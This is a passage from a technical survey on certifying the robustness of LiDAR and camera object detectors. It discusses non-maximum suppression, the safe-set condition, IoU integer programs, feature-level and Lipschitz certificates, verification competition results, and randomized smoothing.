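| Change | Scores of A, B, C | Deletions | Boxes returned |
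|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | A deletes B | A, C |
| A moves 0.2 m away from B | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | B deletes C | A, B |
| A's score falls | 0.75, 0.80, 0.70 | B deletes A and C | B |

C has the same score and position in all three rows, yet it survives only in the first. Such an effect can spread further through longer chains of boxes. A verifier that enumerated every possible processing order would have to check up to 3.6 million orders for ten boxes with overlapping score intervals.

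### A good box and a bad rival

Suppose box A always has an IoU of at least 0.75 with the true car and a score in [0.70, 0.85]. Box B has the car's size but sits 1.1 m too far forward, so its IoU with the car is 0.56, below the required τ = 0.7. B's score lies in [0.60, 0.75], and its IoU with A can exceed η = 0.5.

If A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.75, NMS keeps B and deletes A, so the certificate fails. If the upper bound on B's score were 0.65, A would outrank B on every altered scan, so B could never delete A. The certificate would then hold as long as no other box could delete A.

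The detector may still keep the car when the certificate fails, because A's lowest score and B's highest score may never occur together. For example, suppose the scores are 0.775 + 0.075t for A and 0.675 + 0.075t for B, where t ranges over [−1, 1]. These formulas produce the intervals above, but A always leads by 0.10. Since NMS depends only on the order of the scores, a verifier with linear bounds can bound the difference between the two raw outputs directly. Each rival box adds one row to the final backward pass.

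### The safe-set condition

Liu and colleagues give a condition that avoids following the algorithm step by step. Let Z be a set that contains every output the network can produce under the allowed perturbations, such as the box formed by all the output intervals. A candidate box i is safe if it meets two conditions:

1. For every output in Z, box i has the object's class, a score at or above the cut-off, and an IoU of at least τ with the true box.
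2. No output in Z contains another box of that class that passes the cut-off, scores at least as high as i, has an IoU of at least η with i, and has an IoU below τ with the true box.

If at least one box is safe, NMS returns a correct box for every output in Z. If NMS keeps a safe box i, condition 1 makes it a correct detection. If NMS deletes i, the box that deleted it has the same class, scores at least as high and overlaps i by at least η, so by condition 2 it has an IoU of at least τ with the true box. NMS also returns this box, because only kept boxes can delete others and NMS never removes a kept box.

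The proof depends only on the box that suppressed i, so the earlier suppression steps don't matter. Condition 2 also covers ties, because it includes rival boxes whose scores equal i's.

With interval bounds, a rival is harmless if any one of these tests succeeds:

- Its upper score is below the cut-off or below i's lower score.
- The upper bound on its IoU with i is below η.
- The lower bound on its IoU with the true box is at least τ.
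- It never has the object's class.

The test on the rival's fit is useful for LiDAR detectors because certification would often fail if it required one of a car's positive anchors to outrank all the others. The safe-set condition allows their ranking to change as long as all their boxes fit the car.

Condition 2 applies to every anchor in the scan, including distant ones. For boxes with parallel sides, an IoU of 0.5 with a 3.9 m car requires the centres to be within 1.95 m of each other. If an anchor is centred outside a 6.4 × 6.4 m block around the car's centre, its predicted box would therefore have to be centred at least 1.25 m from the anchor's centre, or about 0.3 anchor diagonals. The verifier must either rule this out with bounds on the anchor's offsets or show that the anchor's score stays too low.

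The safe-set condition doesn't cover limits on the number of boxes. The verifier can check these limits, whether they apply before or after NMS, with the same count it uses for CenterPoint's K highest heatmap cells. Any box that deletes i scores at least as high as i, so it is within the limit if i is. Some code also runs NMS across all classes together, so a pedestrian box can delete a car box. The verifier must then treat every overlapping box of another class as a bad rival.

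The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it still requires a single box that fits the car for every output in Z. Splitting the perturbation set can remove this requirement, since each part needs only its own safe box.

### The integer program

For each box i, Liu and colleagues compute the highest IoU threshold at which i is still safe. This threshold is the smaller of two numbers, τ₁ and τ₂. The first, τ₁, is the lowest IoU between i and the true box over all outputs in Z, or 0 if the class or score can be wrong. The second, τ₂, is the lowest possible IoU between the true box and any box that can delete i, or 1 if no box can delete i. The largest threshold over all boxes is the certified IoU of the object.

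In the example, τ₁ is 0.75 and τ₂ is 0.56, so A is safe for thresholds below 0.56. This is enough for τ = 0.5 but not for τ = 0.7. If B's upper score falls to 0.65, τ₂ becomes 1 and the certified IoU rises to 0.75.

Each network output is a variable in the program, limited to its range. The edges of the boxes are linear functions of these variables. The width of the overlap is

max(0, min(right edges) − max(left edges)),

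and the height has the same form. Binary variables select the branch of each minimum and maximum, and the areas are products of two variables, which makes the program a mixed-integer one with quadratic constraints. Liu and colleagues solve it with Gurobi, a commercial optimizer.

The IoU is a ratio, which the solver can't minimize directly. To test whether the IoU is always at least t, the program minimizes (overlap − t · union) and checks that the result isn't negative. A binary search on t narrows the bound to within 0.00001 in 17 solver runs. Simple tests on the intervals remove most candidate boxes before the solver starts, so checking one object against all of them took only 4.9 seconds on average.

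The printed pseudocode compares each candidate only with boxes whose class is uncertain. Read literally, it misses a badly placed box that certainly has the object's class, such as B in the car example. An implementation should follow the two conditions instead.

### Output ranges from random samples

Liu and colleagues estimate the set Z needed for the safe-set test from random samples, because YOLO networks are too large for the bounds they considered. This gives a statistical certificate for the unmodified detector.

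They first run the network on 30,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image and record the largest deviation of each output. They then draw 5,000 new copies and find the smallest factor c by which all these deviations must grow to cover the new outputs. Only one number, c, has to fit the second batch, so the required sample size doesn't depend on how many outputs the network has. If a fraction α of the perturbations may fall outside Z and the confidence is 1 − β, the second batch needs at least

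2·ln(1/β)/α + 2 + 2·ln(2/α)/α

samples. With α = β = 0.0099 this is about 2,007, well below the 5,000 they used.

If the integer program then finds an output in Z that would lose the object, the method uses 2,000 more samples to estimate its distance from the outputs the network really produces. If the distance is at most 0.01, the output counts as a real failure. Otherwise the method cuts a ball of that radius out of Z and runs the program again. Each round of this refinement weakens the guarantee, which covers 99% of perturbations at 99% confidence with no refinement and 98% at 98% confidence after one round. This takes 37,000 samples per object in total.

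The experiments covered medium and large versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11. The test set was 100 images with more than 520 objects from COCO, a public collection of annotated photographs. Random noise changed each pixel value by up to 1/255 or 2/255. The score cut-off was 0.25, η was 0.45, and τ was 0.5 or 0.7.

At τ = 0.5, the method certified 85% to 97% of the objects that stayed detected in a separate test with a million random perturbations. Of the certified objects, 98.6% to 100% passed that test. For the large YOLO11 at 1/255, the method certified about 374 of 527 objects. One round of refinement raised the certified IoU by 0.08 to 0.17 on average.

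The comparison method estimated the IoU bounds directly from a million samples. With that many samples it covered only 86% of perturbations at 98% confidence, and it would have needed about 11.6 million for the same guarantee as Liu and colleagues' method, which took between a tenth and a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues also measured the distance between each certified IoU and the lowest IoU found by projected gradient descent, an attack that searches for the most harmful perturbation. The average distance was between 0.39 and 0.53 for their method and between 0.47 and 0.62 for the comparison method.

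These distances are absolute values, so they don't show which of the two IoUs was lower. A bound for random noise can exceed an IoU that an attack has reached, which a worst-case bound never does. The smaller distance therefore isn't evidence that the certificate holds against attacks.

Random changes to a LiDAR scan can affect a score far less than the worst-case change. As a simplified example, suppose a score is the sum of the 300 coordinates of a car's 100 points, and each coordinate moves independently and uniformly within ±ε. The score then has a standard deviation of 10ε, while the worst displacement changes it by 300ε. Among 35,000 random draws, the largest change is typically about 42ε, so the sampled range covers about a seventh of the true range.

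Sampling has an advantage for LiDAR because the samples pass through the real voxelization and sparse layers, so those steps need no bounds. At the 16.2 ms per scan that Lang and colleagues measured for PointPillars, 37,000 passes would take about ten minutes. The certificate would cover a stated noise distribution, not every scan in the displacement set.

The NMS part doesn't depend on sampling, so the safe-set test gives a deterministic certificate if Z comes from sound bounds. For small networks, Liu and colleagues also derive a sound version of the refinement, which raised the certified IoU on Cohen and colleagues' six-layer runway detector. With a different test at the NMS stage, the framework can also certify that no false boxes appear. On ten images, this version certified 86% to 92% of the robust cases and none of the non-robust ones.

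### Rotated boxes seen from above

The program of Liu and colleagues assumes that all boxes are aligned with the same axes. PointPillars (Lang and colleagues) ignores rotation in its NMS, so the program can still describe which boxes suppress each other there. It has to use the same unrotated rectangle as the code, which might be the box with its heading dropped or a larger rectangle around the rotated box. The IoU with the true box still depends on the heading, so condition 2 combines two different measures of overlap.

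If the detector uses rotated boxes in NMS, the overlap of two boxes is a polygon with up to eight corners, and its area has no simple quadratic formula to use in the program. The verifier can use bounds instead, reusing the lower bounds on a rotated box's IoU with the true box from decoding. The safe-set test also needs an upper bound on the IoU between two uncertain boxes, to show that a rival overlaps box i too little to delete it.

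That upper bound can reuse the same geometry. Set both boxes to their largest sizes and middle headings, and let I₀ be the largest overlap over all allowed positions. If the headings can differ from the middle by up to δ, adding δ·(l² + w²)/4 for each box gives an upper bound I on the overlap. With a₁ and a₂ as the smallest allowed areas of the boxes,

IoU ≤ I / (a₁ + a₂ − I).

Two 3.9 × 1.6 m boxes have their centres 2 m apart along their length. Each centre can move by ±0.2 m in both directions, and each heading can change by ±0.05 rad. With both headings at the middle of their ranges, the largest overlap is 3.68 m², and the two heading terms add 0.44 m². This gives an upper bound of 0.49 on the IoU, while the true maximum is about 0.42. Since the bound is below the threshold η = 0.5, neither box can delete the other. Intersecting the rectangles that enclose all positions of each box would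 give a bound of 0.72, which is too loose to rule out deletion.

Lowering the NMS threshold η lets more boxes suppress the car's box. A box of the same size as the car can do so from up to 1.3 m away along the car's length at η = 0.5, and from up to 2.1 m at η = 0.3.

CenterPoint's standard NMS, which Osterburg and colleagues call CircleNMS, avoids the rotation problem because it doesn't use box size or heading. It deletes a box if its centre is too close to the centre of a higher-scoring one. In the example above, the smallest possible distance between the centres is 1.6 m. The safe-set proof still holds with distance in place of IoU, because the only fact it uses about IoU is that the code compares it with a threshold.

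### Replacing NMS

Raising the threshold η is the simplest way to get more boxes through NMS, but it also lets through duplicates. *Learning non-maximum suppression* (Hosang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) describes the choice of a fixed threshold as a trade-off between missed objects and false detections, both of which lower mean average precision (mAP). In *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling* (2026), raising the pedestrian threshold of a roadside LiDAR detector from 0.3 to 0.7 increased overall mAP from 0.075 to 0.430, because the lower value had removed boxes around people who stood close together. At a threshold of 1, which switches suppression off, mAP fell to 0.038. A certificate that only requires a correct box would still be easy to obtain at this last setting, since it ignores duplicates.

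#### Enclosing the overlapping boxes

*Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (Cheng, 2020) replaces NMS with non-max-inclusion. The algorithm takes the highest-scoring box, groups it with all remaining boxes that overlap it strongly, and returns one box that encloses the group. It then repeats with the boxes that are left. Cheng applies it to PIXOR, a LiDAR detector that predicts boxes on a BEV grid, and only in a critical area near the vehicle.

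Every box above the score cut-off ends up in exactly one group, and the box returned for each group encloses all its members. This guarantees that if any box above the cut-off contains the whole object, some returned box does too, regardless of how the scores rank. The groups can still change abruptly, but this only changes how much extra space the returned boxes cover.

The network's predicted box may miss part of the car, so Cheng also derives how much to enlarge it. Suppose the box's centre can be wrong by 0.21 m in each horizontal direction, its size by 5% and its heading by 0.05 rad. The position error needs a margin of √(0.21² + 0.21²) ≈ 0.30 m, and the size and heading errors need another 0.14 m. Adding the total margin of 0.44 m on every side enlarges a predicted box of 3.9 × 1.6 m to about 4.8 × 2.5 m.

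Enclosing the group also enlarges the box. In PIXOR, whose output cells are 0.4 m wide, up to 20 boxes can belong to one car. Cheng reports that, in a prototype he calls non-optimal, the enclosing box can be 60% wider and 30% longer than the highest-scoring one. A box enlarged by these amounts has an IoU of 0.48 with the original, so it would fail an IoU requirement of 0.5 even if the original matched the car exactly. The certificate must therefore require containment instead of IoU. Cheng gives no false-alarm rate and treats false alarms as a performance issue, not a safety issue. But a parked car that appears to be 2.6 m wide could make a vehicle brake or swerve unnecessarily.

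#### Local peaks and learned filters

CenterPoint's peak test needs no sort. It compares each cell with all its neighbours, including those that aren't peaks, so deleting one cell can't cause or prevent the deletion of another. A change in one cell's value can change the result only for that cell and the eight around it. The test leaves duplicates when one object produces two separate peaks. With 0.8 m cells, two peaks 1.6 m apart on the same car both survive, and CenterPoint needs CircleNMS to remove one.

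Osterburg and colleagues tested several replacements for CircleNMS on the same CenterPoint boxes from nuScenes. Soft-CircleNMS lowers the scores of nearby boxes instead of deleting them. GossipNet3D and D2D-Rescore are small networks that adjust each box's score using information about the other boxes, and the detector then returns the 300 highest-scoring boxes.

| Filter | mAP | Time on CPU | Time on GPU |
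|---|---|---|---|
| CircleNMS | 56.2% | 4.7 ms | 14.8 ms |
| Soft-CircleNMS | 53.7% | 6.7 ms | 26.8 ms |
| GossipNet3D | 58.4% | 180.7 ms | 7.8 ms |
| D2D-Rescore | 57.5% | 9.4 ms | 6.7 ms |

CircleNMS deletes some accurate boxes. When only detections within 0.5 m of the object's centre were counted, D2D-Rescore found 92% of the cars and 81% of the trucks, while CircleNMS found 84% and 61%.

Soft-CircleNMS removes the jump at the distance threshold but keeps the one caused by sorting boxes by score. When two boxes' scores cross, the penalty moves from one box to the other. The learned filters do not penalize boxes by score order, but the verifier has to bound another network. D2D-Rescore uses six transformer layers, which multiply uncertain values together and apply a softmax. GossipNet3D passes information only between boxes within 5 m of each other, so two boxes that cross this distance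 start or stop influencing each other abruptly.

#### Detectors trained to need no NMS

A detector can also learn to produce one box per object. DETR, a transformer-based image detector, matches each training object to exactly one of a fixed number of outputs and penalizes duplicates. At inference, it keeps only the highest-scoring outputs. Versions for 3D detection exist, but Osterburg and colleagues note that their memory demands and latency limit real-time use in vehicles.

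YOLO26, a convolutional detector for camera images, uses one-to-one matching. According to the developer's own figures, reviewed by Chakrabarty (2026) in *YOLO26*, the largest model reaches about 57.5% mAP on COCO, higher than its NMS-based predecessor YOLO11, and processing on CPUs is about 43% faster. The models also differ in training and architecture, so the accuracy figures don't isolate the effect of removing NMS.

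Without NMS, condition 2 of the safe set no longer applies. The verifier still has to bound the score and the box, and show that the output stays among the K highest-scoring. However, one-to-one training may make the choice of output less stable, because it trains neighbouring outputs to score low when one of them detects the object. A small perturbation could then move the detection to a neighbouring output.

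Suppose outputs A and C both fit the car, with scores in [0.2, 0.8] and [0.3, 0.9] that always sum to 1.1. With a score threshold of 0.5, neither output passes on every altered scan, so a certificate for a single output fails. But the higher score is always at least 0.55, so at least one output always passes. A verifier with linear bounds can prove this by bounding the sum of the scores. Separate intervals are not enough, because they include cases where both scores are below 0.5.

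## Certifying only part of the pipeline

Every step between the points and the final boxes loosens the bounds, and current tools don't support all of the steps, so researchers have mostly proved properties of one part of a detector. The table lists three kinds of partial certificate. If a network has Lipschitz constant L (last row), a change of length r in its input changes its output by at most L·r.

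| Partial certificate | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-level certificate | If no value in a chosen internal layer changes by more than ξ, the outputs stay within set limits | Which point movements keep the features within ξ |
| Raw-output certificate | For every allowed input, some output box has the right class and a high enough score | Whether NMS returns a correct box |
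| Lipschitz bound | An input change of length r moves the outputs by at most L·r | How much moving points change the network's input, and what NMS does with the new outputs |

### Hardening PIXOR near the vehicle

PIXOR turns the scan into a grid of point densities with 0.1 m cells and processes it with 2D convolutions. For each 0.4 m square on the ground, it outputs a score, the cosine and sine of the heading, the x and y offsets of the car's centre, and the logarithms of the width and length. Cheng derives the requirements for this network from what the rest of the vehicle can tolerate. In a critical area close to the vehicle, the detector must find every car, and any error in the box must be small enough for the motion planner's safety buffer to absorb. Elsewhere, ordinary accuracy is enough. The priority on avoiding missed cars applies to self-driving vehicles. In driver-assistance systems,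 Cheng considers false alarms the greater danger because unnecessary braking can cause rear-end collisions.

The hardened detector keeps PIXOR's trained backbone and attaches two heads to it. The original head now covers only the non-critical area, and a second head covers the critical area. Cheng retrains only the second head. During this training, Cheng replaces each feature value v that enters a chosen layer with the interval [v − ξ, v + ξ] and uses IBP to propagate the intervals to the outputs.

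The robust loss compares these output intervals with the labels. For a square that contains the centre of a car, it is

max(0, t − p₋) + ½ Σₖ (dist(o₋ₖ) + dist(o₊ₖ)).

Here t is the score threshold, p₋ is the lower bound on the score, and o₋ₖ and o₊ₖ are the bounds on the other six outputs. dist measures how far a value lies outside the interval [yₖ − δₖ, yₖ + δₖ] around the label yₖ. (The printed formula is also positive inside the interval, but Cheng's PyTorch version correctly returns 0 there.) In a square without a car, the first term penalizes an upper score bound above t instead. Unlike an ordinary regression loss, which reaches zero only when the prediction equals the label, this loss reaches zero once all the bounds lie within the tolerances δₖ. Both of Cheng's lemmas assume a loss of zero.

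Lemma 1 converts the tolerances into a margin around the predicted box. Let l and w be the predicted length and width, and let l₊ and w₊ be the largest true values that the tolerances allow. Let κ be the largest heading error that the tolerances on the cosine and sine allow. The margin at the front and rear must exceed

√(δₓ² + δᵧ²) + max ½(w₊ sin a + l₊ cos a − l),

where the maximum runs over heading errors a between −κ and κ. The formula for the left and right sides swaps the roles of length and width. The enlarged box then contains the true one. The margin has to go on every side. If it were added only once to the total length, as the wording of the lemma might suggest, one end of a displaced car could stick out.

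The size tolerances affect the margin most, because they apply to base-10 logarithms. With every δₖ at 0.01, a predicted box of 3.9 × 1.6 m must be extended by about 7 cm at each end and 6 cm on each side, to 4.04 × 1.72 m. At a tolerance of 0.1, the true length can exceed the predicted length by up to 26%, and the enlarged box is about 5.5 × 3.1 m.

Lemma 2 is the feature-level certificate. If a labelled scan has a robust loss of 0 for a perturbation of ξ, the lemma covers every scan whose features at the chosen layer each differ by at most ξ from those of the labelled scan. For these scans, the score stays at or above the threshold in squares with a car and at or below it in squares without one. In squares with a car, every other output also stays within δₖ of its label. Cheng's non-max-inclusion, which replaces NMS, then returns a box that contains the car if the boxes have the margin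 from Lemma 1.

The guarantee needs a label, so it applies only to annotated scans on which the loss is zero, not to the scans a vehicle records while driving. Cheng claims it only for the training data, although a verifier could compute the same bounds on annotated test scans.

### The preliminary test

Cheng's appendix reports a first experiment with an open-source version of PIXOR on KITTI. The critical area extends 30 m ahead and 15 m to either side, which reduces the output from 35,000 squares to 5,625 and lets training run on one graphics card with 11 GB of memory. The perturbation enters three layers before the output, with ξ = 0.001. Some models with only standard training already had a robust loss of 0 with a score threshold of 0.5 and all tolerances at 0.01. Cheng takes this as a sign that the network inherently tolerates very small feature changes and suggests raising ξ, but reports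 no results for larger values.

The printed code does not support even this limited finding. It treats positive and negative weights separately in the first two perturbed layers, as IBP requires, but then passes the lower and upper values through the final output layers without this separation. For an output a − b with a and b both in [0, 1], the code computes 0 − 0 for the lower bound and 1 − 1 for the upper bound, so it returns [0, 0], while the true range is [−1, 1]. A loss of 0 from this code therefore doesn't meet the condition of Lemma 2, which assumes sound bounds.

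The correct bounds would be easy to compute. Despite comments about ReLU, the code applies no activation function between the perturbed layers, so the path from the perturbed features to the raw outputs is one affine map. Its exact bounds are the unperturbed output ± hₖ, where hₖ is ξ times the sum of the absolute weights of the combined filter. Because a convolution uses the same weights everywhere, hₖ is the same for every square, except near the border, where it may be smaller. The check then needs seven constants and, for each labelled car, the test |oₖ − yₖ| + hₖ ≤ δₖ on the six box outputs and a similar test on the raw score.

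### From feature changes to point movements

Lemma 2 assumes that no feature changes by more than ξ and gives no way to find the point movements for which this is true. Let g(X) be the list of features that scan X produces at the chosen layer. A certificate for a point displacement radius ε also needs a proof that

|gₘ(X′) − gₘ(X)| ≤ ξ for every feature m and every scan X′ within ε of X.

In Cheng's experiment, the whole backbone lies between the points and the perturbed layer, so this missing proof covers most of the network.

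The earlier pillar with three points shows how small ε might have to be when ξ = 0.001. Its single feature is ReLU(10·d + 0.3), where d is a point's offset from the pillar's mean. If no point leaves its pillar, an offset can change by up to 4ε/3 and the feature by about 13ε, so ε can be at most 0.075 mm. If the point near the wall crosses it, the neighbouring pillar's feature jumps from 0 to 0.3, which is 300 times ξ. PIXOR's input has the same weakness, because a point that crosses a cell wall changes the density of two cells by a fixed amount, however little it moves. Whether such a jump exceeds ξ after the backbone depends on the weights.

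Closing the gap therefore requires a sound bound on the encoder that accounts for points that can change cell, followed by bounds on every layer up to the perturbed one. A verifier with these bounds can compare the largest feature deviation with ξ, but a single ξ must then cover the most sensitive feature in the whole area. Passing each feature's own interval into the head gives tighter results and makes Lemma 2 unnecessary as a separate step.

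Moving the perturbed layer only shifts work between the feature-level certificate and the bounds that connect it to the input. If the layer sits directly behind the PointPillars encoder, encoder bounds are enough to close the gap, but the feature-level certificate must then cover up to 16 convolutions, whose interval bounds are loose. If it sits just before the output, the certificate is nearly trivial, but closing the gap requires bounds through the 16 convolutions. A feature-level result should therefore always state the layer as well as ξ.

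An engineer can test a radius by displacing the points at random, or with an attack, and recording the largest feature change. A change above ξ shows that Lemma 2 does not cover that radius, but finding no such change doesn't prove that it does. A feature-level certificate can also be useful without any link to the points. For example, if the vehicle's hardware rounds the features to multiples of 0.002 before the head, no feature changes by more than 0.001, and a sound version of Cheng's certificate covers the rounding.

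### Raw outputs of image detectors

Verifiers have made more progress by starting at the input and stopping before NMS, though on small image detectors, which have no voxels. In VNN-COMP 2025, a verification competition reported by Kaulen and colleagues, one benchmark uses a simplified version of the detector YOLOv2. The team behind alpha-beta-CROWN proposed the benchmark, replaced the detector's original backbone with a much smaller one and trained the network on attacked images. The network takes images of 52 × 52 pixels and predicts five boxes for each cell of a 13 × 13 grid, which gives 845 candidate boxes with 25 numbers each.

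The property holds if, for every allowed change to the image, at least one box predicts the same object with a confidence above a threshold. As in the LiDAR property, the box may differ between altered images, so the verifier only has to show that the suitable boxes never all fail on the same image.

The benchmark had 72 instances. The competition limits each benchmark to six hours in total, so a tool has five minutes per instance on average. No tool found a counterexample.

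| Tool | Instances reported as proved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NNV | 71 | 98.6% |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 61 | 84.7% |
| NeuralSAT | 52 | 72.2% |
| PyRAT | 40 | 55.6% |

NNV's lead may come partly from a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Besides its sound methods, the tool has one based on conformal prediction, which estimates output ranges from samples. Its developers use this method for larger networks, and the competition report doesn't state which method produced the 71 results. On another benchmark, for classifying CIFAR-100 images, NNV reported 190 proofs, 19 of which counted as wrong when the organizers accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by no more than 0.000001. The 61 instances of alpha-beta-CROWN are the better estimate of what deterministic methods achieved.

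The YOLO network's size is hard to judge from the report. Its overview lists between 1 and 308 inputs, but the benchmark's 52 × 52 colour images have 8,112 values each. The parameter range in the same row, 22,000 to 37 million, is therefore doubtful too. The part of the PointPillars BEV image that influences a single output location has 1.4 million values, about 170 times as many as one of the benchmark's images.

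Two other benchmarks in the same competition show that the number of free inputs matters. The CCTSDB-YOLO network has about 100,000 parameters, but only two of its input values vary. Both tools that entered solved all 39 instances, proving 11 and finding counterexamples for 28. A benchmark from Collins Aerospace has 1.2 million inputs, about as many as a 640 × 640 colour image. Both tools that entered found counterexamples for all six instances, so the results don't show whether either could prove anything at that size.

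Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report newer results from the next edition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. That edition took place in Lisbon and again used standard formats for networks and properties.

A proof of the YOLO property doesn't show that NMS will return a correct box. In the earlier example, the good box A could satisfy the property on every altered scan, and NMS could still delete it because of the badly placed rival B. The verdict "proved" also doesn't include the output intervals that the safe-set test needs. A verifier can either export these intervals or put the safe-set conditions into the property itself. The second approach requires extra layers that compute box overlaps, because the competition's property format handles only simple comparisons of outputs. The competition's electrical grid benchmark already adds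 layers at the end of its networks to calculate how far a prediction violates the physical constraints, because the format has no trigonometric functions.

### Capping the network's sensitivity

Certification is fast once the Lipschitz constant is known, because it takes one ordinary forward pass. If a box's raw score lies m above the threshold and the map from input to score has Lipschitz constant L, no input change with norm less than m/L can push the score below the threshold.

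Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is intractable, but the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound. When changes are measured by Euclidean length, the constant of a linear or convolutional layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix. In ordinary networks the product tends to be too large to be useful, so *LipSSD* modifies the image detector SSD to keep it small. It rescales and orthogonalizes the weights of each convolution to keep the singular values close to 1. It also replaces ReLU with GroupSort, which preserves Euclidean length because it only sorts values within small groups, and replaces most max pooling with a pooling that takes the square root of the sum of squares. One overlapping max pool remains and multiplies the bound by 3.

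The limit on the Lipschitz constant covers the backbone, the additional feature layers and the classification head. The head that predicts box offsets is unconstrained, because researchers don't yet know how well Lipschitz networks can handle regression. That head still has a finite Lipschitz constant, which a verifier could compute from its weights, but training doesn't keep it small. Score thresholding and NMS are the same as in the original SSD.

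The KITTI experiments used camera images at 1024 × 1024 pixels with three classes. SLipSSD, a variant with rescaled layers, is more accurate but has a larger constant. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5 for attacks of Euclidean length 1.

| Model | No attack | Attack on class scores | Attack on box positions | Attack that makes objects vanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
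| SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 63.8 | 76.3 |
| LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 75.9 |

At length 3, LipSSD kept 48.9 under the attack on box positions and SSD kept 7.0. An attack of length 1 spread evenly over the image's 3.1 million values changes each one by about 0.14 of a brightness step on a scale of 0 to 255, though an attack can also concentrate on a few pixels. On Pascal VOC, a benchmark with 20 classes, LipSSD's accuracy without an attack fell from 78.7 to 56.6. Training took about twice as long, but inference has no extra overhead.

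All these figures measure resistance to particular attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them. The paper gives no certificates and leaves certified detectors to future work, explaining that IoU matching, NMS and box regression make guarantees difficult to obtain for detection. Researchers have already certified Lipschitz networks for classification and segmentation, which labels every pixel.

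In a LiDAR detector, a Lipschitz bound can start at the BEV image, provided an encoder bound limits how much that image changes. It can't start at the points, because the step from points to cells jumps at the cell walls and so has no finite Lipschitz constant L. Suppose 44 isolated points each move into an empty neighbouring pillar, and every pillar involved has a feature vector of length 1. Each crossing removes one vector and adds another, so the image changes by √88 ≈ 9.4. With L = 1, the score would need a margin of 9.4. The calculation also counts changes that are too far from the car to affect its score, unless the verifier restricts it to the receptive field.

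An ordinary sparse convolution without a bias equals a dense convolution and has the same Lipschitz constant, but a submanifold convolution has no finite constant when inactive sites can become active. With the kernel (1, −2, 1) and neighbours of 3 and 2, the output at an inactive site is 0. If the site becomes active with a feature of 0.001, the output jumps to 4.998. Orthogonal weights can't prevent this, since the mask causes the jump.

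### A classical detector beside the network

None of these partial certificates connects displaced points to the final list of boxes. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves bounds for a classical algorithm, Depth Clustering, rather than for the network. The algorithm could run beside the network and catch obstacles that it misses.

They first reduce what the algorithm has to output. To avoid a collision, a vehicle needs to know that something is there, how far away it is and which part of the road it blocks. The vehicle doesn't need the object's class, and it needs the object's height only to tell whether it can pass underneath. Underestimating the distance is safe for this purpose, but overestimating it needs a strict limit.

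The proof concerns the algorithm's first step, which separates the road from everything standing on it. A rotating LiDAR has its lasers stacked vertically, so each direction yields a column of points from near to far. The algorithm computes the slope between successive points in a column. On a flat road the slope is about 0 degrees. If the slope changes by more than a threshold, here 10 degrees, the algorithm assigns that point and all later ones in the column to an obstacle.

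Bansal and colleagues show that this step detects an upright obstacle on flat ground if and only if at least two beams hit it, or one beam hits it and the slope from the last road point to that hit exceeds the threshold. Two hits are enough because the slope is 0 degrees on the road and 90 degrees between two points on a vertical face. At most one other slope lies in between, so one of the two changes must be at least 45 degrees.

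Suppose the sensor is 2.18 m above the road, the beams are 0.3 degrees apart and an obstacle stands 30 m away. A beam that points 4.1 degrees down hits the obstacle 3 cm above the road, and the next beam is 19 cm above the road at that distance. A 10 cm obstacle receives one hit at a slope of about 1 degree, and the algorithm classifies it as road. A 20 cm obstacle receives two hits, and the algorithm detects it. With the beam angles of the Waymo sensor, the smallest height that the algorithm is guaranteed to detect stays below 0.5 m everywhere within 75 m.

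Bansal and colleagues extend the analysis to tilted obstacles, objects that start above the ground, slopes in the road and errors in the measured range, which correspond to displacement along the ray. In the example, range errors of ±2 cm can tilt the apparent face from 90 to about 75 degrees, so one of the slope changes is still at least 37 degrees. In PointPillars, the same 2 cm would put between 25% and 32% of the points within reach of another pillar. The slope test is more stable because it compares neighbouring points using a generous threshold, while a voxel grid compares each point with fixed boundaries.

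The proof relies on three conditions. Every beam that meets a solid surface must return a signal, which excludes fog, rain, very absorbent materials and an attacker who deletes points. The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, about 18 cm at 75 m. At least one point must lie on the road in front of the obstacle, so the roof sensor alone doesn't cover the first 6.7 m.

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from Waymo. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 lay beyond the minimum distance and posed a collision risk. The automatic evaluation counted an obstacle as detected if the algorithm covered at least 75% of its width as seen from the vehicle and overestimated its distance by no more than 10 cm plus 5% (2.1 m at 40 m). By this criterion, the algorithm detected 7,402 obstacles. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand, attributed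 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to obstacles that the algorithm had split into several boxes, and concluded that it had missed none. The result is less independent than the count suggests because it relies on their manual inspection, and they did not measure false alarms.

A robustness certificate covers small changes to one recorded scan, while this proof covers every obstacle that meets its conditions, including obstacles that appear in no dataset. But it gives no class or certified box, because it does not cover the later steps that group points into boxes. The algorithm is also fast enough to run alongside a detector, with a reported 40 ms for about 170,000 points on a single core of an embedded processor. Bansal and colleagues propose comparing its output with the network's and braking if the network has missed something, but they leave the integration to future work. Until someone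 measures the false alarms, it is unclear how often such a vehicle would brake unnecessarily.

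## Smoothing the whole pipeline with random noise

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the points of a scan, runs the complete detector, repeats this many times and combines the outputs, for example by taking the median score. The robustness proof depends only on the noise distribution, so it holds for any function that turns a scan into a number. Because the method only samples the detector's final output, voxelization, sparse convolution and NMS need no bounds.

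The noise also removes the jumps at the cell walls. In the earlier PointPillars example, a point changed pillar when it moved from x = 0.159 m to 0.161 m. If the method adds normal noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.25 m, the point lands to the left of the wall in 50.2% of runs before the move and 49.8% after it. Random sampling in overfull cells is not a problem either, as long as every run makes a fresh draw, because the draw is then another source of randomness in the output.

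### How far the median can move

Chiang, Curry and colleagues introduced median smoothing for image detectors in 2020. Let g(X) be a number that the detector computes from scan X, such as the score of a car's box. The method adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each point coordinate and outputs the median of g over this noise.

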